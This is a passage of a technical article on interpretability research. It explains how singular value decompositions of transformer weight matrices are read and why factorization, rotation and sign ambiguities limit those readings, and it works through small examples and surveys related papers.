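# Sign, rotation and factorization ambiguities in singular value decompositions of network weights

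## Singular vectors and the weights of an attention head

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple matrices, ordered from largest to smallest. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, apply it to the weights of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The SVD turns each large, unlabeled table of weights into a ranked list of paired directions. Researchers then try to identify what each direction represents, such as a topic, a part of speech or a feature of an image. The SVD leaves some properties of these directions undetermined, which affects how far such interpretations can be trusted.

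### The decomposition

Let $M$ be a real matrix of rank $r$. Its SVD is

$$M=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_r>0 .$$

The vectors $v_i$ have length one and stand at right angles to each other, and so do the vectors $u_i$. The numbers $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. Each term $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$ is a matrix of rank one, which means that its output is always some multiple of $u_i$. Multiplying $M$ by a vector $x$ makes the roles plain:

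$$Mx=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,(v_i^\top x)\,u_i .$$

The dot product $v_i^\top x$ measures how much of $v_i$ there is in $x$. The term multiplies that amount by $\sigma_i$ and adds the result to the output along $u_i$. So the right singular vector $v_i$ is an input direction, and the left singular vector $u_i$ is the matching output direction.

A small case can be worked by hand. Take

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}6&8\\4&-3\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^\top M=\begin{pmatrix}52&36\\36&73\end{pmatrix}.$$

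The input directions are the eigenvectors of $M^\top M$, and the singular values are the square roots of its eigenvalues. The eigenvalues must add up to 125 (the trace) and multiply to 2,500 (the determinant), so they are 100 and 25, and the singular values are 10 and 5. Solving for the eigenvectors gives $v_1=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $v_2=(0.8,\,-0.6)$. Multiplying each by $M$ gives $(10,0)$ and $(0,5)$, so $u_1=(1,0)$ and $u_2=(0,1)$, and the decomposition is

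$$M=10\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}+5\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $x=(1,2)$, the two dot products are 2.2 and −0.4. The output is therefore $22u_1-2u_2=(22,-2)$, which matches direct multiplication. The dot product with $v_2$ is negative, so the second term points opposite to $u_2$.

The singular vectors are ranked by how much $M$ lengthens them. $v_1$ is the unit vector that $M$ lengthens most, $v_2$ is the one it lengthens most among those perpendicular to $v_1$, and so on. Keeping only the first $k$ terms gives the rank-$k$ matrix closest to $M$ in the sum of squared errors in the entries, so analysts begin at the top of the list. However, the ranking treats all unit inputs alike, while a trained network receives some inputs more often than others.

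### One attention head

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this vector the residual stream. Every layer applies a linear map to the residual stream, computes something from the result, and adds its output back in. Saying that a layer "reads from" the stream just means that it applies the linear map, and saying that it "writes to" the stream just means that it adds its output. Each layer is either an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, or an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each token's vector separately through a hidden layer of neurons. An attention layer followed by an MLP layer makes a block.

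An attention layer is usually described as stacking the results of its heads and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the outputs, so an analyst can study one head at a time.

Write $d_{\text{model}}$ for the width of the residual stream and $d_{\text{head}}$ for the much smaller width of a head's internal vectors. The head has four matrices. The query, key and value matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each map a residual vector down to $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers back up to $d_{\text{model}}$. Leaving aside biases, normalization and some ways of encoding position, the head works as follows. For a token $i$ and each token $j$ that it can look back to, it computes the score

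$$(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)=x_i^\top\,(W_Q^\top W_K)\,x_j .$$

After a fixed rescaling, the softmax function turns the scores for token $i$ into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The head then adds to the residual stream of token $i$ the vector

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j .$$

The four matrices appear in these formulas only as two products. The QK matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV matrix $M=W_O W_V$ determines what it carries over from them. These products are used for analysis. Software that runs the model doesn't multiply them out, because doing so would waste computation.

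In the SVD of an OV matrix, $v_i$ is a direction that the head reads from the token it attends to, and $u_i$ is the direction it writes to the attending token. In the SVD of a QK matrix, both singular vectors are directions that the head reads, $u_i$ from the query token and $v_i$ from the key token. Each term $\sigma_i\,(u_i^\top x_{\text{query}})(v_i^\top x_{\text{key}})$ only raises or lowers the attention score and writes nothing to either token.

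These statements assume that vectors are columns. Much of the literature and code uses rows instead, which transposes the OV matrix and swaps the roles of the left and right singular vectors. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) writes the product as $W_V W_O$, and in *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, the left singular vectors are the inputs. It is easy to mix up the conventions when taking a formula from one paper to another. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) decomposes $W_O W_V$ as $USV$ and translates the rows of $V$ into tokens to find what a head encodes. Those rows are the head's input directions if vectors are columns, but would be its output directions in row-vector code, where the product is reversed.

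The OV matrix is large but has low rank. The documentation page *gpt config* lists GPT-2 medium, a model that recurs in this literature, with 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and a residual stream 1,024 wide, which leaves 64 dimensions per head. Each OV matrix is therefore 1,024 by 1,024, but its output depends only on the 64 numbers that $W_V$ produces and is always a combination of the 64 columns of $W_O$. Its rank is thus at most 64, and at least 960 of its 1,024 singular values are zero. The same bound holds for the QK matrix. An analyst has at most 64 pairs of directions to look at in each matrix, few enough to inspect by eye.

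Singular vectors are also useful because they do not depend on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues observed that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate it, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore no particular reason to expect an individual coordinate to be meaningful. Singular vectors rotate with the stream. The same researchers summarized OV matrices with eigenvectors, which a matrix maps to multiples of themselves. Eigenvectors work well for detecting heads that copy tokens, but most of what a head might do involves reading one thing and writing another, which the SVD allows for.

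### Reading the vectors as words

Beren Millidge and Sid Black, then at the company Conjecture, began the practice of interpreting the singular vectors of a language model's weights in a 2022 post, *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable*. Researchers had already decomposed neural network weights, but Millidge and Black added a way to read the result without running the model on any data. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) credits them with relating the singular vectors of OV matrices to the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final residual vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

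One way to interpret a weight matrix is to compute its SVD, take the singular vectors that have the width of the residual stream, and multiply each by the unembedding as if it were the model's final state. This gives about 50,000 token scores per vector, and the researcher then checks whether the highest-scoring tokens have something in common. In head 10 of layer 22 of GPT-2 medium, Millidge and Black found one vector whose top tokens concerned writing, two for recordings, two for journals and newspapers, and one for social media. The first vector of a head commonly gave only the most frequent words.

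They applied the recipe to OV matrices and to the input and output weights of MLP layers, and reported that roughly 70 to 80% of the top 50 singular vectors were highly interpretable in the later blocks of the network. As a control, they ran the same procedure on random Gaussian matrices and saw no semantic structure. This rules out the possibility that the unembedding produces coherent word lists from any direction, but the test is lenient because a trained matrix differs from Gaussian noise in many ways besides meaning. *Small Singular Values Matter* makes a more formal comparison, using random matrix theory to predict the singular values of a matrix with no learned structure. The largest singular values of trained transformer weights depart from this prediction, as one would guess, but so do the smallest, whose vectors are left out of top-50 lists.

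The post's 70 to 80% figure is based on human judgement and is uncertain. For the MLP input weights of GPT-2 medium, Millidge and Black labelled 960 directions by hand, 40 in each of 24 layers, at about three a minute. They accepted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80% of its listed tokens fitted one theme. By these labels, the share of interpretable directions rose with depth in the network and fell towards the lower-ranked vectors. They then had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in three sizes of GPT-2, with a second prompt to check each label. This again found 70 to 80% of directions interpretable, but the share did not decline with rank, a mismatch that Millidge and Black called a major inconsistency. They had no correct answers for checking either method, and they suspected that the automated one accepted too many directions as interpretable.

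In one of the heads Millidge and Black showed, some singular vectors followed punctuation patterns and others were unreadable. Most vectors in the first few layers could not be interpreted, and the method did not work on QK matrices. They attributed the QK failure to attention scores depending more on syntax and position than on meaning. If so, the problem is in translating the vectors into words, and the singular vectors of a QK matrix might still correspond to something the model uses.

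In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) give a reason to think that this alignment occurs. They define a feature as a direction in the residual stream that represents a concept and plays a part in the computation. They trained a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions and one attention head, which had to attend whenever one feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. After training, the QK matrix had a single large singular value, with $u_1$ along the query feature and $v_1$ along the key feature. In a larger run with 20 such pairs, each with a different target strength, all the pairs aligned with singular vectors and the singular values followed the target strengths.

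Their theorem for the one-pair case shows that training leads to $u_1\propto\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1$, where $x_1$ is the query feature and $\Sigma_X$ is the sum of $xx^\top$ over all the features $x$ that can occur in query tokens. A matching formula gives $v_1$ on the key side. The singular vector lies exactly along the feature if the features spread evenly in all directions or if the feature is perpendicular to all the others. Otherwise the two directions generally differ. With several pairs, the singular vectors can match several features at once only if those features are nearly perpendicular, because singular vectors are always perpendicular to one another. The toy model's features became nearly perpendicular during training. The features of GPT-2 and Pythia can't be observed directly, but Franco and colleagues confirmed that a few singular directions account for most of an attention score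 in these models, as alignment predicts. This support is indirect, but it is stronger than the word lists alone could give.

Others have extended the practice. Ahmad and colleagues separate several subfunctions inside single heads. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak, 2026) treats the singular vectors of MLP weights as pairs of "detectors" and "effectors". *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) reports readable word clusters in the output layers of models as large as GPT-OSS-120B.

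### What the decomposition leaves open

All of these readings attach a meaning to individual vectors, but three ambiguities prevent a head's behaviour from determining those vectors uniquely. The factorization ambiguity affects the choice of which matrix to decompose, because many different pairs of value and output matrices have the same product and so give the same head. The query and key matrices have the same freedom, as *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) explains. The rotation ambiguity arises when two or more singular values are equal or too close to tell apart. The matrix then fixes the space that their vectors span but not the individual directions within it. The sign ambiguity matters when an analyst turns a vector into a list of words, because reversing both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged, so nothing in the decomposition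 marks one end of the direction as positive.

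## Choosing the matrix: the value-output product or its factors

A model file stores an attention head's value matrix $W_V$ and output matrix $W_O$ separately, but many different value matrices produce exactly the same head when the output matrix changes to match. Decomposing $W_V$ alone to learn what the head reads, or $W_O$ alone to learn what it writes, can therefore mislead.

### Many pairs of factors, one head

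Let $B$ be any invertible matrix of size $d_{\text{head}}$ by $d_{\text{head}}$, and change the two factors as follows:

$$W_V\to BW_V,\qquad W_O\to W_OB^{-1}.$$

The head's output depends on the factors only through their product, which stays the same:

$$(W_OB^{-1})(BW_V)=W_OW_V .$$

$B$ changes the coordinates of the head's internal value vector $W_Vx$, and $B^{-1}$ undoes the change before the head's output reaches the residual stream. This is a reparameterization, a change of weights that doesn't change the function the network computes. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) gives the result for column vectors. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) gives it for row vectors, so there the inverse multiplies the value matrix on the right.

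For a small example, take a residual stream of width three and a head dimension of two:

$$W_V=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_O=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The product is the diagonal matrix with entries 2, 1 and 0. Its top input direction is $(1,0,0)$, with singular value 2. The new factors are

$$BW_V=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_OB^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

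and they multiply to the same diagonal matrix. The singular values of the value matrix, however, have gone from 1 and 1 to 1.618 and 0.618. Its top input direction is now $(0.526,\,0.851,\,0)$, about 58 degrees from the product's. An analyst who decomposed this value matrix would conclude that the head reads mostly the second coordinate, although the head responds to the first twice as strongly. The original value matrix is no better as a guide, because its two singular values are equal and so it has no top direction at all. The output side moves less in this case: the top output direction of the new $W_O$ is $(0.967,\,-0.257,\,0)$, about 15 degrees off.

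If both factors have rank $d_{\text{head}}$, the only pairs with the same product as $(W_O, W_V)$ are $(W_OB^{-1}, BW_V)$ with $B$ invertible. Suppose that $W_OW_V=W_O'W_V'$. The rows of $W_V$ and the rows of $W_V'$ both span the row space of the product, so $W_V'=BW_V$ for exactly one invertible $B$. Substituting gives $W_OW_V=W_O'BW_V$. Since $W_V$ has full row rank, it cancels on the right, which leaves $W_O'=W_OB^{-1}$. The product therefore determines the two factors up to the choice of $B$, which does not affect what the head does, so the product is the matrix to decompose for claims about what the head does.

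The identity is exact in algebra but only approximate in a computer, which rounds the new weights when it stores them. Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, searched for equivalent weights that compress to smaller files, and had to separate changes that left the sampled outputs identical from changes that left them equal only within a numerical tolerance. Testing the identity on a real model should therefore show differences about the size of rounding error.

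### What the change of coordinates preserves

The product $W_OW_V$ is the same for every choice of $B$, and so are its singular values and, to the extent that the product determines them, its singular vectors. Its nonzero eigenvalues, which Elhage and colleagues used to detect copying heads, equal those of the smaller matrix $W_VW_O$. The change of basis by $B$ turns this smaller matrix into $B(W_VW_O)B^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues.

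The subspaces that the head reads from and writes to also do not change. The head reads from the span of the rows of $W_V$, and $B$ mixes these rows without changing their span. The head writes to the span of the columns of $W_O$. If both factors have full rank, these are also the spans of the product's input and output directions. If $W_O$ had lower rank, part of what $W_V$ picks up would never reach the output, and the product's input directions would span a smaller subspace than the rows of $W_V$.

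The coordinates of the value vector are not invariant. For the input $x=(3,1,0)$, the original value vector is $(3,1)$ and the new one is $(4,1)$, yet both versions of the head write $(6,1,0)$. Angles between value vectors also change: the inputs $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ have perpendicular value vectors under $W_V$, but value vectors 45 degrees apart under $BW_V$. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the general argument for queries and keys. A fixed inner product that gave the same answer in every coordinate system would have to stay the same when all the vectors are multiplied by a constant $c$. That multiplies the inner product by $c^2$, so it would have to be zero. The same argument applies to values. Statements such as "coordinate 17 of this head detects dates" and coordinate-by-coordinate comparisons of two heads therefore depend on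 the stored coordinates.

The norm and the singular values of a single factor depend on the split as well, and so does the size of its gradient. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product. By the chain rule, the gradients of the factors are

$$\nabla_{W_V}=W_O^\top G,\qquad \nabla_{W_O}=GW_V^\top .$$

Multiplying $W_V$ by a number $c$ and dividing $W_O$ by $c$ leaves $G$ unchanged, but divides the value matrix's gradient by $c$ and multiplies the output matrix's gradient by $c$. This rescaling can affect which heads engineers keep, because they use gradient norms to judge which heads are important. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, ranked heads by gradient norm, rescaled the factors of different heads by different amounts, confirmed that the predictions were unchanged, and ranked the heads again. In 66 layer-level tests on text classifiers, the top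 three heads before and after rescaling typically had one head in common.

Pruning by such rankings can give very different results for models that make identical predictions. In Kim's most extreme case, which rescaled queries and keys, 22 heads were pruned from each of two equivalent versions of a sentiment classifier, and the two sets of pruned heads differed in four heads. One pruned model scored 50.92% and the other 94.84%. Mild rescaling of values and outputs produced a gap of 17.89 percentage points on a paraphrase task. Kim also proves that, if every head's gradients are nonzero, suitable rescaling can put the heads in any order.

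Kim chose these rescalings to expose the problem, so the gaps do not measure how badly rankings go wrong on untouched models, but they do show that the gradient norm of a factor can't be a property of the head's function. Removing a head and measuring the effect on the output avoids the problem. Kim's other remedies include a score based on the gradient of the product, restricted to changes that keep its rank at $d_{\text{head}}$. This score has the same value for every $B$ and can be computed from the factors' gradients. Kim notes that pruning with an invariant score can still damage accuracy. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore, in *Hide & Seek*, trace a similar fault in measures of sharpness (how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights) to the same symmetries of attention.

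### How much freedom a transformer has

The query and key matrices have a matching freedom. For any invertible $C$, replacing $W_K$ by $CW_K$ and $W_Q$ by $C^{-\top}W_Q$ leaves the QK matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ unchanged. The basis for queries and keys can be changed independently of the basis for values. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that these two freedoms and reordering the heads are the only reparameterizations of standard attention. The proof assumes full-rank projection matrices and a technical condition on the attention patterns the heads can produce.

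The size of the freedom is easy to check. An invertible 64 by 64 matrix has $64^2=4{,}096$ adjustable entries, and each head has two such matrices, $B$ and $C$. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads therefore has

$$12\times12\times2\times64^2=1{,}179{,}648$$

redundant dimensions, which agrees with Wang and Wang's figure of over 1.1 million for a model with 110 million parameters. This is about 1% of the weights. Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, reached the same number by a separate route and added 293,761 dimensions for rotations of the whole residual stream, for a total of 1,473,409 in the smallest GPT-2. Those extra rotations carry the singular vectors along with the stream, so they create no new difficulty for the choice of matrix.

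Wang and Wang also tested the changes on pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Valid changes preserved the outputs to machine precision, and invalid ones caused large errors. This confirms that the listed changes preserve the outputs, but only the proof can show that the list is complete, because no experiment can try every other change.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) builds on a related theorem that requires every head in a layer to have a different QK matrix. If two heads had the same QK matrix, they would have the same attention weights $A_{ij}$, and their joint output would be $\sum_jA_{ij}(M_1+M_2)x_j$, where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are their OV matrices. This output depends only on the sum of the OV matrices, which could be divided between the heads in many ways. Two QK matrices are almost never exactly equal in trained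 weights, but when two heads have nearly identical attention patterns, their individual OV matrices are less informative about the layer's behaviour than the sum is.

Value biases fit into this account with a small addition. Many models add a constant vector $b_V$ to the value vector, which makes the head's output

$$\sum_jA_{ij}W_O(W_Vx_j+b_V)=\sum_jA_{ij}W_OW_Vx_j+W_Ob_V ,$$

because the attention weights add up to one. The bias contributes the same vector $W_Ob_V$ wherever the head attends, and it has no effect on the OV matrix. A change of coordinates turns $b_V$ into $Bb_V$, which leaves $W_Ob_V$ as it was. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, a documentation page for a Python library that interpretability researchers use, describes an option that moves these constants into the layer's output bias, so that the analyst can set them aside.

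Many recent models save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one value matrix and one key matrix. Each head $h$ in a group keeps its own output matrix $W_O^{(h)}$, but the group has a single $W_V$. Replacing $W_V$ by $BW_V$ therefore requires replacing every $W_O^{(h)}$ in the group by $W_O^{(h)}B^{-1}$, with the same $B$. *GaugeQuant* (2026) accordingly counts one change of basis per shared value head. Each product $W_O^{(h)}W_V$ is still invariant, so the analyst can decompose it as before. However, all the heads in a group must read from the subspace spanned by the rows of $W_V$, so finding that their input directions lie in one subspace of dimension $d_{\text{head}}$ reveals nothing about what training did. The heads can still rank the directions within that subspace quite differently, because their output matrices differ.

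Rotary position encoding restricts the freedom for queries and keys. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, the score between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ is

$$(R_mW_Qx_m)^\top(R_nW_Kx_n)=x_m^\top W_Q^\top R_{n-m}W_K\,x_n .$$

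There is now a rotation between the two matrices, so $C^{-1}$ and $C$ cancel only if $C$ gives the same result whether it acts before or after the rotation, for every distance $n-m$. Tran and colleagues show that this leaves only changes that rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates separately. With one angle and one scale per pair, each head has $d_{\text{head}}$ free numbers instead of $d_{\text{head}}^2$, or 64 instead of 4,096 when $d_{\text{head}} = 64$. Wang and Wang give the same reduction in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*. There would be more freedom if two pairs rotated at the same rate, because $C$ could then mix them.

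Rotary encoding applies no rotation between $W_V$ and $W_O$, so the freedom for values is the same with or without it. Van Nierop's table gives 201 million redundant dimensions for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, using a formula that assumes full freedom for queries and keys, but LLaMA uses rotary encoding, which reduces that freedom. With 80 layers of 64 heads of dimension 128, the correct total for the attention heads is about 84.5 million, while the formula gives about 168 million.

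A rotary head has a separate QK matrix, $W_Q^\top R_{n-m}W_K$, for each distance $n-m$, and the singular vectors of these matrices generally differ. Decomposing $W_Q^\top W_K$ describes the head only at distance zero, where a token attends to itself. However, the individual coordinate pairs of a rotary head's queries and keys are meaningful, because each pair rotates at its own rate.

MLP layers are different because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron between the input and output weights, which prevents general mixing of neurons. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) lists the transformations that remain possible. With the GELU function, which GPT-2 uses, even rescaling the input weights and compensating in the output weights changes the result. GPT-2's MLP matrices can therefore legitimately be decomposed one at a time, as Millidge and Black did. SwiGLU layers, common in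 newer models, compute each neuron as the product of a gate and a linear term. Multiplying a neuron's linear weights by $c$ and dividing its output weights by $c$ leaves the function unchanged. Doing this to only some neurons changes the relative lengths of the rows in the linear weight matrix, so the matrix's singular vectors depend partly on an arbitrary scale for each neuron.

### Canonical splits

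Some uses require actual factors and not just their product, for example when a program expects a value matrix and an output matrix. A canonical form then helps, that is, a rule that selects one pair from all the equivalent ones. Write the SVD of the product as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are the output and input directions with nonzero singular values and $\Sigma$ is the diagonal matrix of those singular values. The balanced split shares the singular values equally:

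$$W_O=U\Sigma^{1/2},\qquad W_V=\Sigma^{1/2}V^\top .$$

Of all pairs with the given product, this one has the smallest total squared norm, meaning the sum of the squares of all the entries in both matrices. To see why, start from any pair and note that $\sigma_i=u_i^\top W_OW_Vv_i$, which is at most $\|W_O^\top u_i\|\,\|W_Vv_i\|$. Adding this up over $i$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

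$$\sum_i\sigma_i\;\le\;\|W_O\|\,\|W_V\|\;\le\;\tfrac12\left(\|W_O\|^2+\|W_V\|^2\right),$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ on a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The total is therefore never less than $2\sum_i\sigma_i$, and the balanced split attains this value. In the example, the minimum is $2\times(2+1)=6$.

| Split of the example's product | Singular values of $W_V$ | Singular values of $W_O$ | Total squared norm |
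|---|---|---|---|
| Original factors | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 7 |
| After applying $B$ | 1.618, 0.618 | 2.921, 0.685 | 12 |
| Balanced | 1.414, 1 | 1.414, 1 | 6 |
| All singular values in $W_V$ | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 7 |

Weight decay, a standard part of training that keeps shrinking the weights, favours balance. In its simplest form, it adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\|W_O\|^2+\|W_V\|^2)$ to the loss. When training has settled, the gradients of the full objective are zero, so $W_O^\top G=-\lambda W_V$ and $GW_V^\top=-\lambda W_O$. Multiplying the first equation by $W_V^\top$ on the right and the second by $W_O^\top$ on the left makes their left sides equal, and therefore

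$$W_O^\top W_O=W_VW_V^\top .$$

Any pair that satisfies this condition has the form $W_O=U\Sigma^{1/2}R^\top$ and $W_V=R\Sigma^{1/2}V^\top$ for some rotation or reflection $R$. Weight decay thus removes unequal stretching but does not determine the orientation of the head's coordinates, because $R$ does not change the norms.

A perfectly balanced value matrix would have the same input directions as the product, in the same order, so decomposing it alone would be enough to find them. Trained models are unlikely to be exactly balanced, because training stops before the weights have fully settled and because AdamW, a common optimizer, applies weight decay differently from the simple penalty. Kim found that, in eight public checkpoints, equalizing the norms of paired matrices took scale factors between 0.837 and 1.077, which means the ratios of the norms were between about 0.70 and 1.16.

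That is fairly close to equal, but equal norms are a much weaker condition than balance. Suppose $W_V$ has rows $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,2,0)$, and $W_O$ has columns $(2,0,0)$ and $(0,0.5,0)$. Their product is again the diagonal matrix of the example, and a scale factor of 1.04, well inside Kim's range, would equalize their norms. Yet the top input direction of this $W_V$ is perpendicular to the product's. An analyst could test for balance by comparing $W_O^\top W_O$ with $W_VW_V^\top$, but decomposing the product makes the test unnecessary.

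The TransformerLens option `refactor_factored_attn_matrices` rewrites a model's heads in a canonical form. It is labeled experimental and is off by default. In column notation, the option sets $W_O=U$ and $W_V=\Sigma V^\top$, the last split in the table. Since the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the head's internal vector has the same length as the vector it writes. Coordinate $i$ of the value vector becomes $\sigma_iv_i^\top x$, the amount that the $i$-th SVD term contributes. For queries and keys, the option uses the balanced split because nothing distinguishes the two sides. Query and key biases affect the attention scores, so the option first appends them to the matrices as weights on an extra input that always equals one, then decomposes the enlarged product.

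*CLOVER* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to make models smaller. It decomposes the QK and OV products of each head, writes the singular directions back into the factors, and deletes the directions with the smallest singular values. The method requires that nothing nonlinear or position-dependent stand between the factors, so *CLOVER* does not apply it across queries and keys that use rotary encoding. When heads share a value matrix, the best split for each head generally requires a different $W_V$, so writing each head's own split back into the model would mean giving up the sharing.

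A canonical split removes the factorization ambiguity but keeps the SVD's sign and rotation ambiguities. Flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ flips the sign of one coordinate of the value vector, and when singular values are equal, the corresponding coordinates can be rotated among themselves.

### Computing the decomposition from the factors

Decomposing the product doesn't require computing the full matrix. For GPT-2 medium, the OV matrix of one head has 1,048,576 entries, eight times as many as its two factors together. A program working on the full matrix would also return tiny nonzero numbers in place of the many zero singular values, each with a pair of singular vectors determined by rounding error.

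The cheaper method first finds an orthonormal basis for each of the two subspaces, that is, a set of perpendicular vectors of length one. Write $W_O=Q_OS$ and $W_V=TQ_V^\top$, where the columns of $Q_O$ and $Q_V$ are these basis vectors and $S$ and $T$ are small square matrices of size $d_{\text{head}}$. Then

$$W_OW_V=Q_O\,(ST)\,Q_V^\top .$$

If the small matrix has the SVD $ST=P\Sigma N^\top$, the product has the singular values in $\Sigma$, the output directions $Q_OP$ and the input directions $Q_VN$. This works because multiplying by $Q_O$ or $Q_V$ preserves lengths and angles.

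The changed factors from the example show how $B$ drops out. The first two coordinate axes serve as a basis on both sides, so $S$ and $T$ are the nonzero parts of the new factors:

$$ST=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values 2 and 1 can be read off directly, as can the input direction $(1,0,0)$, which was not visible from the value matrix alone. For GPT-2 medium, the small matrix is 64 by 64, and the arithmetic falls by a factor on the order of 100.

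The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/FactoredMatrix.py* (2025) follows this plan and takes the SVD of each factor to get the two bases. Its matrix class can also return the balanced split, and it computes eigenvalues from the small reversed product. The output named `Vh` holds one singular vector per column, rather than one per row as in most numerical software.

### Whether training gives the coordinates a meaning

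All of this concerns the function that the weights compute. One could object that a head's coordinates may still be meaningful because of the way training produced them. Most transformers are trained with Adam or a close relative, which updates each weight $\theta_k$ by

$$\theta_k\to\theta_k-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_k}{\sqrt{\hat v_k}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m_k$ is a running average of that weight's gradient, $\hat v_k$ is a running average of the gradient's square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The division happens separately for each weight, so the result depends on the axes. Suppose two entries in a column of $W_V$ have gradient $(3,1)$. Adam's first step changes both by about the same amount, so it moves them in the direction $-(1,1)$. If the head's coordinates had been rotated so that the whole gradient lay along one axis, Adam would have moved directly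 against the gradient, about 27 degrees from its step in the original coordinates. Plain gradient descent moves directly against the gradient in either case. If the starting weights have no preferred orientation, nothing in plain gradient descent favours one rotation of the head's coordinates over another, whereas Adam might favour some rotations.

*Same Function, Different Trajectory* proves a similar dependence for scale. Kim considers a model with two weights that computes their product $ab$, with the loss $(ab)^2/2$. Starting from $(1,1)$ or from $(c,1/c)$ gives the same function, but after one Adam step the two products differ by $\eta(c+1/c-2)$. With $c=10$ and $\eta=0.01$, the product is 0.980 from the first start and 0.899 from the second. For scale, Kim proves that no standard optimizer, including gradient descent, keeps two such versions equivalent at a shared learning rate. In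 an experiment with a 123.8-million-parameter model, rescaling the paired matrices of a saved checkpoint barely changed its loss. After further training, however, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.78 higher than the untouched copy's.

The coordinates therefore influence training, and the trained weights may carry traces of them, but this doesn't imply that individual coordinates correspond to concepts. Meng and colleagues provide weak evidence on this question. They removed half of the dimensions from the attention heads of GPT-2 XL. Removing the trained coordinates with the smallest norms raised perplexity from 14.78 to 338.9, while removing the weakest singular directions raised it only to 35.12. The trained coordinates of a head also tended to have similar norms, whereas a few singular directions dominated.

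This counts against the idea that training concentrates a head's function in a few coordinates. However, singular directions have a built-in advantage at this task, since dropping the smallest ones gives the closest matrix of lower rank. A head whose 64 coordinates each had a separate and equally important function would also have similar norms and perform badly with half of them removed.

A direct test would compare the trained coordinates with random rotations of them. A researcher could apply many random rotations $B$ to the value vectors, each time applying the inverse to the output matrix so that the model's behaviour doesn't change. They would then measure how sparse the coordinates are over a large body of text, or how often raters who don't know which version they are seeing can name what a coordinate responds to. If the trained coordinates are special, they should score well above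 nearly all of the rotated ones. The rotations have to be random, because a rotation optimized for a purpose can beat the trained coordinates even if the trained coordinates are typical.

Testing whether Adam is responsible would also require training models from several random starts, some with Adam and some with an optimizer that ignores the choice of axes. Another group could be trained with Adam in rotated coordinates. If Adam is responsible, any preferred directions should follow the rotated axes. Deleting a single trained coordinate should also disturb one identifiable behaviour more selectively than deleting a random direction with an equal effect on the loss. Positive results would make the trained coordinates worth examining alongside the singular vectors of the product. The coordinates would still only reflect how a particular set of weights was trained, since rotating them in a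 finished head doesn't change what it computes.

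## Settling normalization, biases and scale before decomposing

The product $W_OW_V$ determines what a head does with the vector it receives, but an analyst can write that vector in different coordinates, and the singular vectors depend on the choice of coordinates. Singular vectors are perpendicular unit vectors, and perpendicularity and length both depend on the dot product in those coordinates. Normalization layers, biases and data all give reasons to change coordinates before decomposing.

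### Lengths and angles are a choice

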